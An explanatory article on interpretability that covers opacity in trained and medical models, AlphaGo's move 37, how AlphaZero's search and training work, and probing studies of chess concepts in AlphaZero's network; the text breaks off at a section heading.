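# Whether people can understand what superhuman and transfer-learned AI systems do with data: AlphaZero and medical models

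## What it means to understand a trained system

In machine learning, an algorithm builds a computer program by fitting it to examples, instead of a programmer writing out its rules. Some of the resulting systems are superhuman, meaning that they reliably outperform the best human experts at a specific task, such as chess or Go. Others, many of them medical, find signals in images or records that no specialist had noticed. Engineers, doctors and regulators are responsible for what these systems do, and researchers disagree about how well any of these people can understand them.

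The best-known example is from March 2016, when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, then one of the strongest professionals in the world. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a way of holding back an opponent's stones before their influence grows, and no professional would have chosen it at that point. *‘알파고 아버지’가 꼽은 전설의 수 ‘37수’* (Kyunghyang Shinmun, 2026) recounts that commentators first took the move for a mistake and only later saw that it had settled the game. Lee thought for more than twelve minutes before replying. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that the engineers examined the algorithm and put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

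Those engineers had written the program and knew that its training began with thousands of expert games and continued with games against versions of itself. According to Google DeepMind, the program has two neural networks, a policy network that selects the next move and a value network that predicts the winner, and combines them with a search through possible continuations. The engineers' figure of 1 in 10,000 measures how unusual the move would be for a person, but does not explain why it was good. One of them, in a documentary that Dean quotes, called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program". That is a fair description of the code, but it leaves out what the networks had learned in training.

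### How training produces a network

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function σ:

a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Each layer of units passes its results to the next, and the last layer gives the answer, such as the probability that a skin lesion is malignant. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which normally stay fixed after training. The values that the units produce for a given input are called activations, and they change with every input.

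Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out the usual procedure for data in which every example carries a correct label. Training starts from initial weights that mean nothing. A loss function measures how far the network's output f(x) lies from the label y, often as the squared difference (y − f(x))². An algorithm, usually some version of gradient descent, then works out how the loss L would respond to a small change in each weight and moves the weight in the direction that lowers it:

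w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After many steps, the developers try the network on a test set, which contains examples not used in training. If it does well, they accept it; otherwise, they adjust the settings and train again. No one ever writes down what the network should look for.

In transfer learning, developers first train a network on a large body of data (pretraining) and then train it further for another task, usually with far less data (fine-tuning). They might pretrain it on millions of everyday photographs and fine-tune it on a few thousand retinal images. A foundation model is a large pretrained model meant to be adapted to many tasks. Transfer learning reduces the need for medical data, which is scarce, but it also means that many of the network's parameters get their values mostly from data that has nothing to do with the disease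 and that the fine-tuning team may never have looked at.

### Four terms for judging a medical model

Reports on medical models often give the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two patients with a disease score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.6 and 0.1. The patient with the disease has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Halving every score would not change the AUC, because it depends only on their order.

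A model can get a high AUC by using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the model is meant to detect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

Developers can check for this kind of error with external validation, which tests the model on data from institutions or populations that did not supply its training data, such as a hospital in another city. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) observes that much medical training data comes from high-level hospitals and that the resulting models are often biased when community clinics use them. But external data exposes a shortcut only if the cue's link to the correct answer is different in that data, so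 a second collection of anglers' photographs would not have revealed the model's reliance on fingers.

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. One common kind is the saliency map, which *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes as a coloured overlay marking the parts of a scan that most influenced the result. Such methods approximate the model's computation, and people disagree about whether an approximation is good enough for a doctor.

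### Training opacity and inference opacity

The training procedure is known. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students in a first machine-learning class often have to program its central algorithm themselves. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) adds that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that its makers can inspect every weight and activation once it is trained, so they have a complete description of it. Yet Lillicrap and Kording write that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, or how a Go network ranks one move above another.

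Hatherley and colleagues apply to medicine a distinction from the philosophy of science between two kinds of opacity. A model has training opacity when experts who inspect it cannot explain how its training data produced its parameters, and inference opacity when they cannot explain why, in general, a given input leads to a given output.

Training opacity arises because the result depends on small details, including the order of the training examples. Stein and Raidl treat training as a complex system of the kind natural scientists study, and they also attribute the opacity to the initial weights and to feedback in the weight updates. They compare the sensitivity to starting conditions to a ball on the peak of a gable roof, where a slight difference in position decides which side it rolls down. They conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible because these properties are part of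 how networks learn.

Inference opacity comes from the model's size. A diagnostic network may have millions of parameters, and a doctor who looked at them would gain no insight into its output for a particular patient. A complete log of the training run would not help the doctor understand that output either.

Models also change after release. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for the trouble users have in understanding a model's outputs across successive versions. People can also fail to understand a model simply because a company keeps its algorithm secret or because they never learned to program. Zhang and Zhang think that regulation and education can reduce these two problems, but that the model's complexity will remain.

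### Five things people mean by "understanding"

Someone who asks to understand a system may want any of the following:

1. to predict what it will output;
2. to know which features of the data it uses;
3. to follow the computation from input to output;
4. to grasp why its choice is a good one;
5. to know when it will fail.

Predicting a system's behaviour is arguably the first test of understanding it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal such as closer control. A person can also predict outputs without knowing the mechanisms, by drawing on experience of what the system has done before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the term "behavioural interpretability" for studying a model only through its inputs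 and outputs. That evidence always comes from a finite set of cases. Superhuman systems pose a further obstacle, because anyone who could predict every AlphaGo move unaided would play as well as AlphaGo.

Knowing which features a model uses is a more modest kind of understanding, and the features are often surprising. Image models tend to rely on texture more than people do, so they may recognise an elephant by its hide where a person would use its shape. This knowledge is partial because it doesn't show how the model combines features.

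Following a trained system's computation can mean tracing every step or finding a shorter description that still accounts for the system's behaviour. The first is always possible, because a computer can print every multiplication, but people want the second. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) remark that researchers do not consider the full computation sufficient for understanding a network. They compare this to the worm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system biologists have mapped in full, with every connection, without understanding it in any meaningful way.

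Whether a short set of rules can capture what a trained system does may depend on the task. Lillicrap and Kording contrast tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but needs only three rules for unbeatable play, with Go, which they guess has 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games. They suspect that any short list of rules for Go would leave out a great deal that matters, and the centuries of instructional books on the game give them some support. This is a conjecture, and they concede that meaningful understanding may still be possible. Researchers have since worked out that one small network does modular addition using a method based on Fourier transforms, which nobody had anticipated.

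Understanding why a choice is good requires knowing something about the game or the disease, beyond how the network works. A full trace of AlphaGo's calculation at move 37 might show that the value network rated the resulting positions highly, but it would not show why such positions are strong. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument that scientific understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", roughly a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models, and not by complexity or opacity in themselves. On that view, medical research could justify relying on an opaque model, and reliance on a transparent one might still lack justification. Hatherley and colleagues accept a related point from critics of post hoc explanation, that showing how a model reached its output does not show that a user ought to believe it.

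Predicting when a system will fail is another kind of understanding. AlphaGo lost the fourth game of the match after responding badly to Lee's move 78, and even a thorough study of move 37 would not necessarily have warned anyone. Hewitt and colleagues note that one meaningless word in a request can drastically change a language model's response, and researchers cannot yet explain why.

The fish recogniser shows that a person can have some of the five without the others. Suppose a researcher covers the hands in a set of photographs and finds that the model no longer reports a fish. She now knows a feature it uses, can predict its output for most anglers' snapshots, and can foresee that it will miss a fish on a reef. She cannot follow the computation, and there is no good reason for her to grasp, because the rule about fingers works only in a collection full of fishermen. A colleague with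 a printout of every weight could, given enough time, work through the arithmetic for any photograph and get the model's exact output without ever noticing that fingers matter.

### What humans know and what the machine represents

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describe human and machine knowledge as two overlapping sets. H is what humans know, including their concepts and the abilities these make possible. M is the knowledge the machine represents internally. The overlap, M∩H, is the knowledge both have. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* gives evidence of such an overlap by showing that many human chess concepts can be read from the network of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess without seeing a human game. H − M is what people know and the machine lacks, such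 as the fact that fingers are not part of a fish. M − H ("M minus H") is machine-unique knowledge.

A strong move that no expert expected may not come from M minus H, the knowledge that a machine has and people lack. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not possess. They count only the last two as superhuman knowledge. A program that wins by checking more variations than a person has time for may have found only what a patient analyst could confirm. M minus H would therefore contain both new concepts and new connections between old ones. Their example, Move 37, looks more like a new connection, since players already knew the shoulder hit but did not expect it to belong in that position. Hewitt and colleagues say that the general concept behind the move, if AlphaGo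 had one, is still not understood.

Taken literally, the set difference also includes useless rules, such as the one about fingers, which a machine represents but people do not use and nobody would want to learn. Schut and colleagues exclude these by defining a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task. Chess suits this definition because centuries of play have recorded H fairly well and game results measure usefulness. Schut and colleagues concede that validation is harder at the frontiers of science or medicine. The benefit could also be greatest there. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 preprint of the same work, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues imagine a system that diagnoses cancer better than doctors do and whose rationale doctors could learn.

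Some people expect the two sets to merge as models grow, because the overlap expanded quickly as models went from barely producing a coherent paragraph to writing poetry and code. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap could seem to narrow while machines were approaching human level, and that superhuman machines will probably widen it. Their reply holds only to the extent that further gains come from new concepts, since faster calculation would add nothing to M − H. They also suspect that the overlap is less tidy than the diagram, because a concept that humans and machines seem to share, such as the sentiment of a text, is likely to differ between them on close inspection.

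### Who has to understand

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes explanation for ordinary people from explanation for theorists. The difference matters for overseers, the people or bodies with the authority to approve a system, restrict its use, overrule it or withdraw it. The only overseer of a game-playing program is usually its developer, who has the parameters and can run any experiment on them.

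A medical model has several overseers with much less access. Regulators decide whether a developer may sell it, largely on the evidence that the developer submits, so they need to know where it will fail. A hospital that buys the model may never see the training data, but it can test the model on its own patients. The clinician must consider one output for one patient, often in a hurry. A saliency map may help the clinician decide, and so may a record of how often the model has been wrong on similar patients. Hatherley and colleagues describe one influential view that a clinician who cannot understand how the model reached its classification has no rational way to settle a disagreement with it.

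## AlphaZero's unfamiliar moves and what players made of them

In December 2017 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, an expert chess player, told a conference that AlphaZero plays unlike a human and unlike other chess programs, "in a third, almost alien, way", even though DeepMind had full access to the program. MIT Technology Review reported the talk in *Alpha Zero’s “Alien” Chess Shows the Power, and the Peculiarity, of AI*. Professional Go players had already been using the same word about AlphaGo. "Alien" could mean that people cannot understand the moves, or only that they had not seen such moves before. Knowing how AlphaZero chooses a move helps to tell which.

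### Learning from the rules alone

Conventional chess programs of that time evaluated a position with a sum that people could read. Stockfish, the open-source program DeepMind chose as AlphaZero's opponent, scored features that people had selected, such as the pieces on the board, king safety and pawn structure. It multiplied each score by a weight and added the results.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, replaced this sum with a single neural network that has two outputs:

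(p, v) = f(s)

The input s is the position. The policy output p gives a probability for each possible move, and the value output v estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. The network starts with random weights, so its first games are random. It learns by playing against itself. For chess, this took 44 million games and about nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games.

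The developers gave AlphaZero the rules, a layout of inputs that matches the board, a cap on the length of games and the typical number of legal moves, which they used to scale random noise. They gave it no human games, opening theory or piece values. Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University who spoke after Hassabis, objected that a lot of human knowledge had still gone into building the program. He was right about the design of the network and the search, but none of that knowledge was about how to play chess well.

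### How the search selects a move

Before each move, AlphaZero runs a tree search rather than simply playing the move to which its network gives the highest probability. The search consists of many simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the value to update its estimate of every move on the path.

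For each move a in a position s, the search keeps three numbers:

- P(s,a), the probability that the policy output gave the move;
- N(s,a), the number of simulations that have tried it;
- Q(s,a), the average value that those simulations returned, from the point of view of the player making the move.

At every position on its path, a simulation takes the move with the highest total of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

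where N(s) is the number of visits to all the moves from s together, and c is a number that controls how much the search explores. According to Straka (2024), in *UCB, Monte Carlo Tree Search, AlphaZero*, c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly as the visits accumulate. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second favours moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks with every visit.

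In this invented example, the search has made 100 visits in total to three possible moves, so √N(s) is 10, and c is 1.25.

| Move | P | N | Q | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a pawn | 0.60 | 79 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Retreat a bishop | 0.30 | 19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Give up a knight | 0.10 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The knight sacrifice has the lowest probability and the lowest average, but the search has hardly explored it, so it gets the next simulation. If the network rates the new position at 0.65 for the side that gave up the knight, the sacrifice's average rises to (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.65) / 3 = 0.25. Its total becomes 0.56, and the search tries it again. If the network rates the position at −0.55, the average falls to −0.15 and the next simulation goes to the bishop.

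This use of averages is unusual among chess programs. Stockfish's search assumed the best reply at every turn, so one badly misjudged position could decide the result. Silver and colleagues suggest that a neural network's errors tend to cancel out when the search averages over many positions.

### How search results become the next training target

During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for each move. In the invented example, the pawn capture might end with 200 visits, the bishop retreat with 120 and the sacrifice with 480. Dividing by 800 gives new probabilities, called π, of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.60. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. Straka explains that in training it picks each of the first 30 moves at random, weighted by visits, and that it also adds noise to the network's probabilities so that it sometimes explores moves it would otherwise neglect.

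The network then learns from the search by gradient descent on this loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

Here z is the final result of the game, θ is the network's parameters and λ is a small constant. The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result, the second is lowest when the network's probabilities p match the search's probabilities π, and the third discourages large weights. In the example, training would raise the network's probability for the sacrifice from 0.10 towards 0.60. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out that π is available as soon as the search ends, but z is available only when the game ends, and the program then attaches it to every position in the game.

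A better network makes the next search stronger, and a stronger search gives the network better targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop in MuZero, a later DeepMind program. The targets consist only of visit frequencies and results, so the procedure never includes the kind of reason a chess teacher would give for the sacrifice.

The developers did not fully explain even the part they wrote by hand. Straka notes that the papers on these programs never discuss why they changed the standard selection formula, and that no published experiments support the constants. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) offered an explanation by showing that the formula makes the visit frequencies track the solution of a known mathematical problem, which is roughly to find the move probabilities with the highest expected value that stay close to the network's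 own.

### The matches against Stockfish

The 2017 preprint reports the first match, in which AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 played 100 games at one minute a move. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It ran on one machine with four of Google's chips, while Stockfish had 64 processor threads and one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed.

Critics said that these conditions held Stockfish back. One gigabyte was too little memory, they argued, and the fixed minute per move prevented the program from spending longer on difficult moves. Stockfish also had no opening book, a store of prepared first moves, and stronger versions of it existed. VentureBeat added that DeepMind's claims had not yet been peer reviewed.

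The peer-reviewed paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, appeared in *Science* a year later. It reports a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, with three hours per side for each game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the main computer chess championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, a score of about 57 per cent. It also won matches against a development version of Stockfish from January 2018, against a version with a strong opening book, and from the opening positions used in the championship. It beat Stockfish even with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time.

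These matches answered the specific objections, but DeepMind had run them all itself. The writer gwern called the new comparisons fairer and noted that the company had released no trained models. In *Alphazero news*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, a member of the team replied that they had published detailed pseudo-code so that others could replicate the work. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, beat Stockfish by 53.5 to 46.5 in a championship final in May 2019, which showed that the method's strength did not depend on DeepMind's choice of conditions. Stockfish has since regained the lead.

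AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so raw computing speed does not explain AlphaZero's advantage over Stockfish. Speed still partly explains its advantage over people. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the *Science* paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) estimate that a grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision and AlphaZero tens of thousands.

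### What looked foreign

Much of AlphaZero's chess was familiar. In training it found the twelve most popular human openings by itself and played them often. The surprises came later in the games. AlphaZero gave up pieces without getting anything back for a long time, whereas most players expect a quick return. It pushed the rook's pawn, at the edge of the board, towards the enemy king. The preprint includes eight games in which AlphaZero had White, and this pawn advanced at least two squares in all of them. AlphaZero also made quiet moves, with no capture or check, in sharp positions, where one mistake can lose the game.

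One of those eight games has all of these features. After 18 moves AlphaZero was a pawn behind, and one of its knights stood beside the black king. A bishop on the other side of the board had been protecting the knight, but Stockfish had just pushed a pawn into the bishop's path. AlphaZero left the knight where it was and moved a rook to an open line in the centre. The black king then took the knight.

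AlphaZero, now a knight and a pawn down, played three unhurried moves. It advanced the rook's pawn two squares to attack a pawn beside the king, then developed its bishop and its other rook. A few moves later the rook's pawn captured its target and Stockfish recaptured. AlphaZero's queen then gave check from a square where a black pawn appeared able to capture it, but the pawn was shielding its king from the bishop and could not. The king stepped aside, so the pawn now threatened the queen, and at move 26 AlphaZero withdrew the queen to the corner of the board.

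The corner looks like a poor place for a queen, which can reach 27 squares from the centre of an empty board but only 21 from a corner. Hassabis had mentioned a queen move to the corner in his talk as one of the program's odder ideas. The purpose of the move in this game became clear over the next five moves. The two sides exchanged bishops next to the black king, and the exchange drew a black pawn away from the edge of the board, opening the line it had stood on. The white queen moved up that line, the white king stepped out of the way, and a rook took the corner behind the queen. The queen and rook now threatened checkmate on the next move, so Black's queen, which had gone to the far side of the board to take a pawn, had to return to defend.

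After more exchanges, AlphaZero had a rook and three pawns against a knight and five pawns at move 39. Chess players usually count a pawn as 1, a knight as 3 and a rook as 5, so each side had 8 points, and AlphaZero had recovered the material it had given up twenty moves earlier.

### Move 37, the predecessor

AlphaGo's shoulder hit against Lee Sedol had caused the same kind of surprise. AlphaGo played the move in the second game of their match, on 10 March 2016, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo, as saying that the move went against all conventional teaching.

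AlphaGo's engineers could estimate the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000 because the policy network had learned to predict human experts' moves. With a probability that low, imitation cannot account for the choice. AlphaGo's search used a selection formula of the same form as AlphaZero's. With a probability of 0.0001 and c at 1.25, an untried move would get a second term of only 1.25 × 0.0001 × 100 = 0.0125 after 10,000 visits to other moves. AlphaGo would therefore choose the move only if it had a high Q, which means that AlphaGo had to rate the positions after it highly.

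*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* concludes that AlphaGo must have learned the move's value during self-play. Self-play involves chance, so a second AlphaGo trained on the same human games might never have explored such moves or learned that they were good. Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that merely calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely AlphaGo is creative."

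A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, its developers, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compared it with a network trained on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things a human beginner learns, much later in its training.

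### Whether people could understand the moves

The strongest case that people can't understand such moves came from Go. In May 2017 DeepMind released 55 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* collected reactions to them that October. Shi Yue, a leading Chinese professional, said they were how he imagined games from far in the future. Michael Redmond, the highest-ranked Western player, had studied them for four months and found the openings the hardest part. He said that people learn Go through stories about what a move is for, and that he struggled to attach a story to some of these moves.

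Redmond also suspected that AlphaGo might be making mistakes in some positions. This weakens the claim that its play was too deep for people, because someone who cannot follow a move cannot tell whether it is brilliant or bad. A record of wins shows that a program's moves are good overall, but some of them may still be mistakes.

Chess players found explanations for AlphaZero's moves sooner. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster, and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, analysed thousands of its games for their book *Game Changer* (2019). In DeepMind's announcement, Sadler says that AlphaZero keeps its own pieces active and mobile while restricting the opponent's, and that its pieces "swarm around the opponent's king". It seems to give less weight to the number of pieces each side has. Chess players already knew these ideas. Sadler compared the games to the secret notebooks of a great player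 from the past, and Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, said that AlphaZero's dynamic style was much like his own.

These remarks come from a company announcing its own success, and the *Science* paper thanks Sadler for analysing games. But anyone can check his explanation against the moves, and it fits the game with the queen in the corner. Stockfish, playing Black, was at least a knight ahead for about twenty moves but was using fewer pieces than AlphaZero. One of its knights did not move until move 36. The rook beside that knight never moved, and AlphaZero captured it at move 39.

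Hassabis also thought people could use the moves, saying in the same talk, "We can graft it into our own play." As a possible explanation for them, he suggested that AlphaZero benefits from not assigning fixed values to pieces as human players do. Watching games cannot establish this claim about what happens inside the network, because a program could give every piece a fixed value and still sacrifice one whenever it scored the attack higher.

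The explanation of the queen move above has the same limit. It relies only on what happened on the board, so it would be just as good if a person had played the move. It leaves out why the policy output gave the move any probability and what affected the value output in the positions that followed. A player may not need to know this to use the idea, but someone trying to predict what AlphaZero will do in an unusual position might.

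A record of AlphaZero's search partly explains why it chose a move. The *Science* paper prints one for a position from another game, with snapshots after 100 simulations, 1,000 and so on up to a million. AlphaZero explored one pawn move but eventually played a different one, and the snapshots show which continuations the search visited most at each stage. A reader can follow the lines that led to the choice, but each line ends in a number from the network that the record does not explain.

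The search and the network also contribute in different proportions to different moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's network without any search, playing the move with the highest probability. It reached a rating of 3,055, against 5,185 for the full program, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Most of the program's superhuman strength therefore depended on the search, although the network guided it. For a single surprising move, comparing the network's initial probability with the move's final share of the search's visits would show whether the network rated the move highly from the start or the search favoured it despite a low initial probability. The network's part remains unexplained in both cases, and researchers have since looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that people would recognise.

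Explanations by consequences are also weak because analysts usually give them after the game, and someone who knows that a move won can nearly always find a reason for it. A reader of Sadler's account would expect AlphaZero to prefer activity to material, but would hardly have expected the queen in the corner at move 26. A stricter test is whether people can use an idea themselves in a new position.

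Nextgov reports that by 2017 Go professionals had begun to copy some of AlphaGo's openings in tournaments, including an early invasion of the corner known as the three-three invasion. Professionals already used this invasion often, but AlphaGo's use of it was unfamiliar. Those who copied it were not yet winning consistently, perhaps because they did not know how to follow it up. In chess, Regan thought that AlphaZero could become a powerful teaching tool, and DeepMind researchers later tested whether grandmasters could learn concepts taken from its network.

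## Searching AlphaZero's network for human chess concepts

Researchers disagree about whether a network that learns on its own will form concepts that people can recognise. If it does, people already have words for much of what it computes; otherwise, an explanation in human terms may have little to do with the actual computation. AlphaZero is a useful test because it was trained without human games.

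### Two views of what capable systems learn

Some researchers expect different learners to converge on similar representations of the world. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world contains high-level patterns, such as trees, that many kinds of learner will discover because they help with prediction. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is easier to measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge towards a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in architecture, training data or whether they process images or text.

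One way to test this is to give two models the same items and compare which items each model represents most similarly. An image model might place a photograph of a horse closest to photographs of donkeys and cows. If a language model places the horse's caption closest to the captions for donkeys and cows, the horse has the same neighbours in both models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

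Some of the measured similarity between models has causes other than convergence. Similarity scores can rise simply because models are larger. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for this, and most of the trend in overall similarity disappeared, although larger models still agreed more about which items are neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) replied that the correction can itself remove the trend, so the broader claim remains open. Shared design also makes models alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights were more similar to each other than trained models were, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 out of 1.

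Even if models converged completely, people might still not understand them, because the models might all arrive at a representation no person would recognise. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) therefore adds a test of whether better models also resemble recorded brain activity more closely, as they should if human brains share the common representation.

The opposing view is that a system's concepts become more foreign once it passes human ability. The best-known version is a curve that Chris Olah, then head of an interpretability team at OpenAI, used to draw. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), and warned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. In Olah's account, the simplest models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused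 versions of them. Concepts then become clearer as models improve, up to about human level. Beyond that, Olah conjectured, models move to "still crisp but now quite alien concepts".

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes, simple models that try to read a concept from a network's activations, for six concepts such as control of the centre. The probes were up to 85 per cent accurate in the early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent accurate in the deep ones. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the layers closest to the final choice of move reflect human thinking less. However, their labelled sets were small, and a deep layer may lack a concept because the network has already used it.

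Both views predict recognisable concepts up to about human level. They are hard to test on most networks, because these learn from photographs and text that people produced and could have picked up human concepts from them. AlphaZero trained without such material, and *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) calls it an ideal independent test for that reason. AlphaZero also extends the question beyond vision and language, where researchers have studied the Platonic hypothesis, according to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026).

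### Turning a chess idea into a number

The main study is *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, which Thomas McGrath, Andrei Kapishnikov and colleagues at DeepMind and Google released as a preprint in 2021 and published in a journal in 2022. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, co-wrote it. The team studied AlphaZero's network without the search, on which most of the program's strength depends. The study is therefore a better test of whether human concepts appear without human data than of what happens far above human level.

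McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as a function that turns a chess position into a number. For the bishop pair, the number is 1 if the player to move has one bishop on light squares and one on dark squares, and 0 otherwise. For mobility, it is a score based on how many squares the player's pieces attack, minus the same score for the opponent. The researchers took 93 such functions, including king safety, threats and the total score of a position, from Stockfish 8, the conventional program that AlphaZero had beaten. They wrote another 116 themselves, mostly for specific patterns such as forks, pins and doubled pawns.

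They then drew positions from 100,000 recorded human games and ran them through the network. It has 20 layers (each one a block of smaller layers), and each layer produces 16,384 activations for a position. For every concept and every layer, the researchers trained a separate probe on up to 100,000 positions:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the layer's activations, and the probe's weights w and constant b are the only values that training changes. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe also passes this sum through a function that turns it into a probability. Training looks for the weights that minimise

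average of (g(z) − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |b|)

The first part is the probe's error. The second part is a penalty on large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. This makes the probe "sparse", meaning that it uses only a small share of the activations. The researchers kept the probe this simple on purpose, because a more powerful one might learn to compute king safety itself, and its success would then reveal little about AlphaZero.

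They tested the probes on 30,000 other positions. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always answers with the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0. A probe that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.8.

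### Why the raw board matters

A high score alone would not show that the network had learned anything, because the board already contains every fact about the position. A network can make some of that information easier to read but cannot add to it, just as decrypting a picture lets a person see what is in the file without adding anything to it.

McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, before the first layer. If a probe predicts a concept well from layer 10 but poorly from the board, the layers in between have computed it. They also trained probes on an untrained network, to check that a large number of activations was not enough by itself to produce high scores. Probes trained on random labels scored zero.

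Piece counts show why the comparison is necessary. Probes could use any layer to predict how many pieces each player had, but they did equally well with the raw board and the untrained network, so this isn't evidence of learning. Probes could predict the difference in material between the two players only after the network was trained, and they did better with deeper layers.

### What the probes found

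The researchers saved copies of the network throughout a million training steps and repeated the probing on each copy. They plotted the scores for each concept on a grid of layers against training steps. They called these what–when–where plots, because each shows what concept a probe can detect, when in training it becomes detectable and where in the network.

In many of the plots, scores stay low for about the first 32,000 steps, then rise quickly. In the trained network, they increase over the first ten layers or so and then level off. Probes predicted simple concepts with high accuracy, such as whether the player can capture the opponent's queen. They also did well on Stockfish's total score, a much more complex concept that combines material, mobility, king safety and everything else the program evaluates. The r² for this score was above 0.75 from layer 10 onwards after 64,000 steps.

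Probes for whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move kept improving with depth throughout the network. To detect such a threat, the network has to represent the opponent's possible next moves, so it seems to look at least one move ahead even without the search.

The findings on king safety and mobility are stronger evidence for convergence than the finding on check. Check is part of the rules, so any network that proposes legal moves needs something like it. Players developed the ideas of king safety and mobility over centuries, and neither is in the rules, so it is more striking that a self-taught network makes them easier to read.

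Outside researchers had no access to AlphaZero's network, so Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated the experiment on its open-source counterpart, Leela Chess Zero. They probed twelve saved versions of a network with the same architecture for eight concepts, and their results were very similar to DeepMind's. The probes could detect check first, and threats to either queen soon after. This confirms the method and the result, but does not show how much the result depends on the shared architecture.

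### Material first, king safety later

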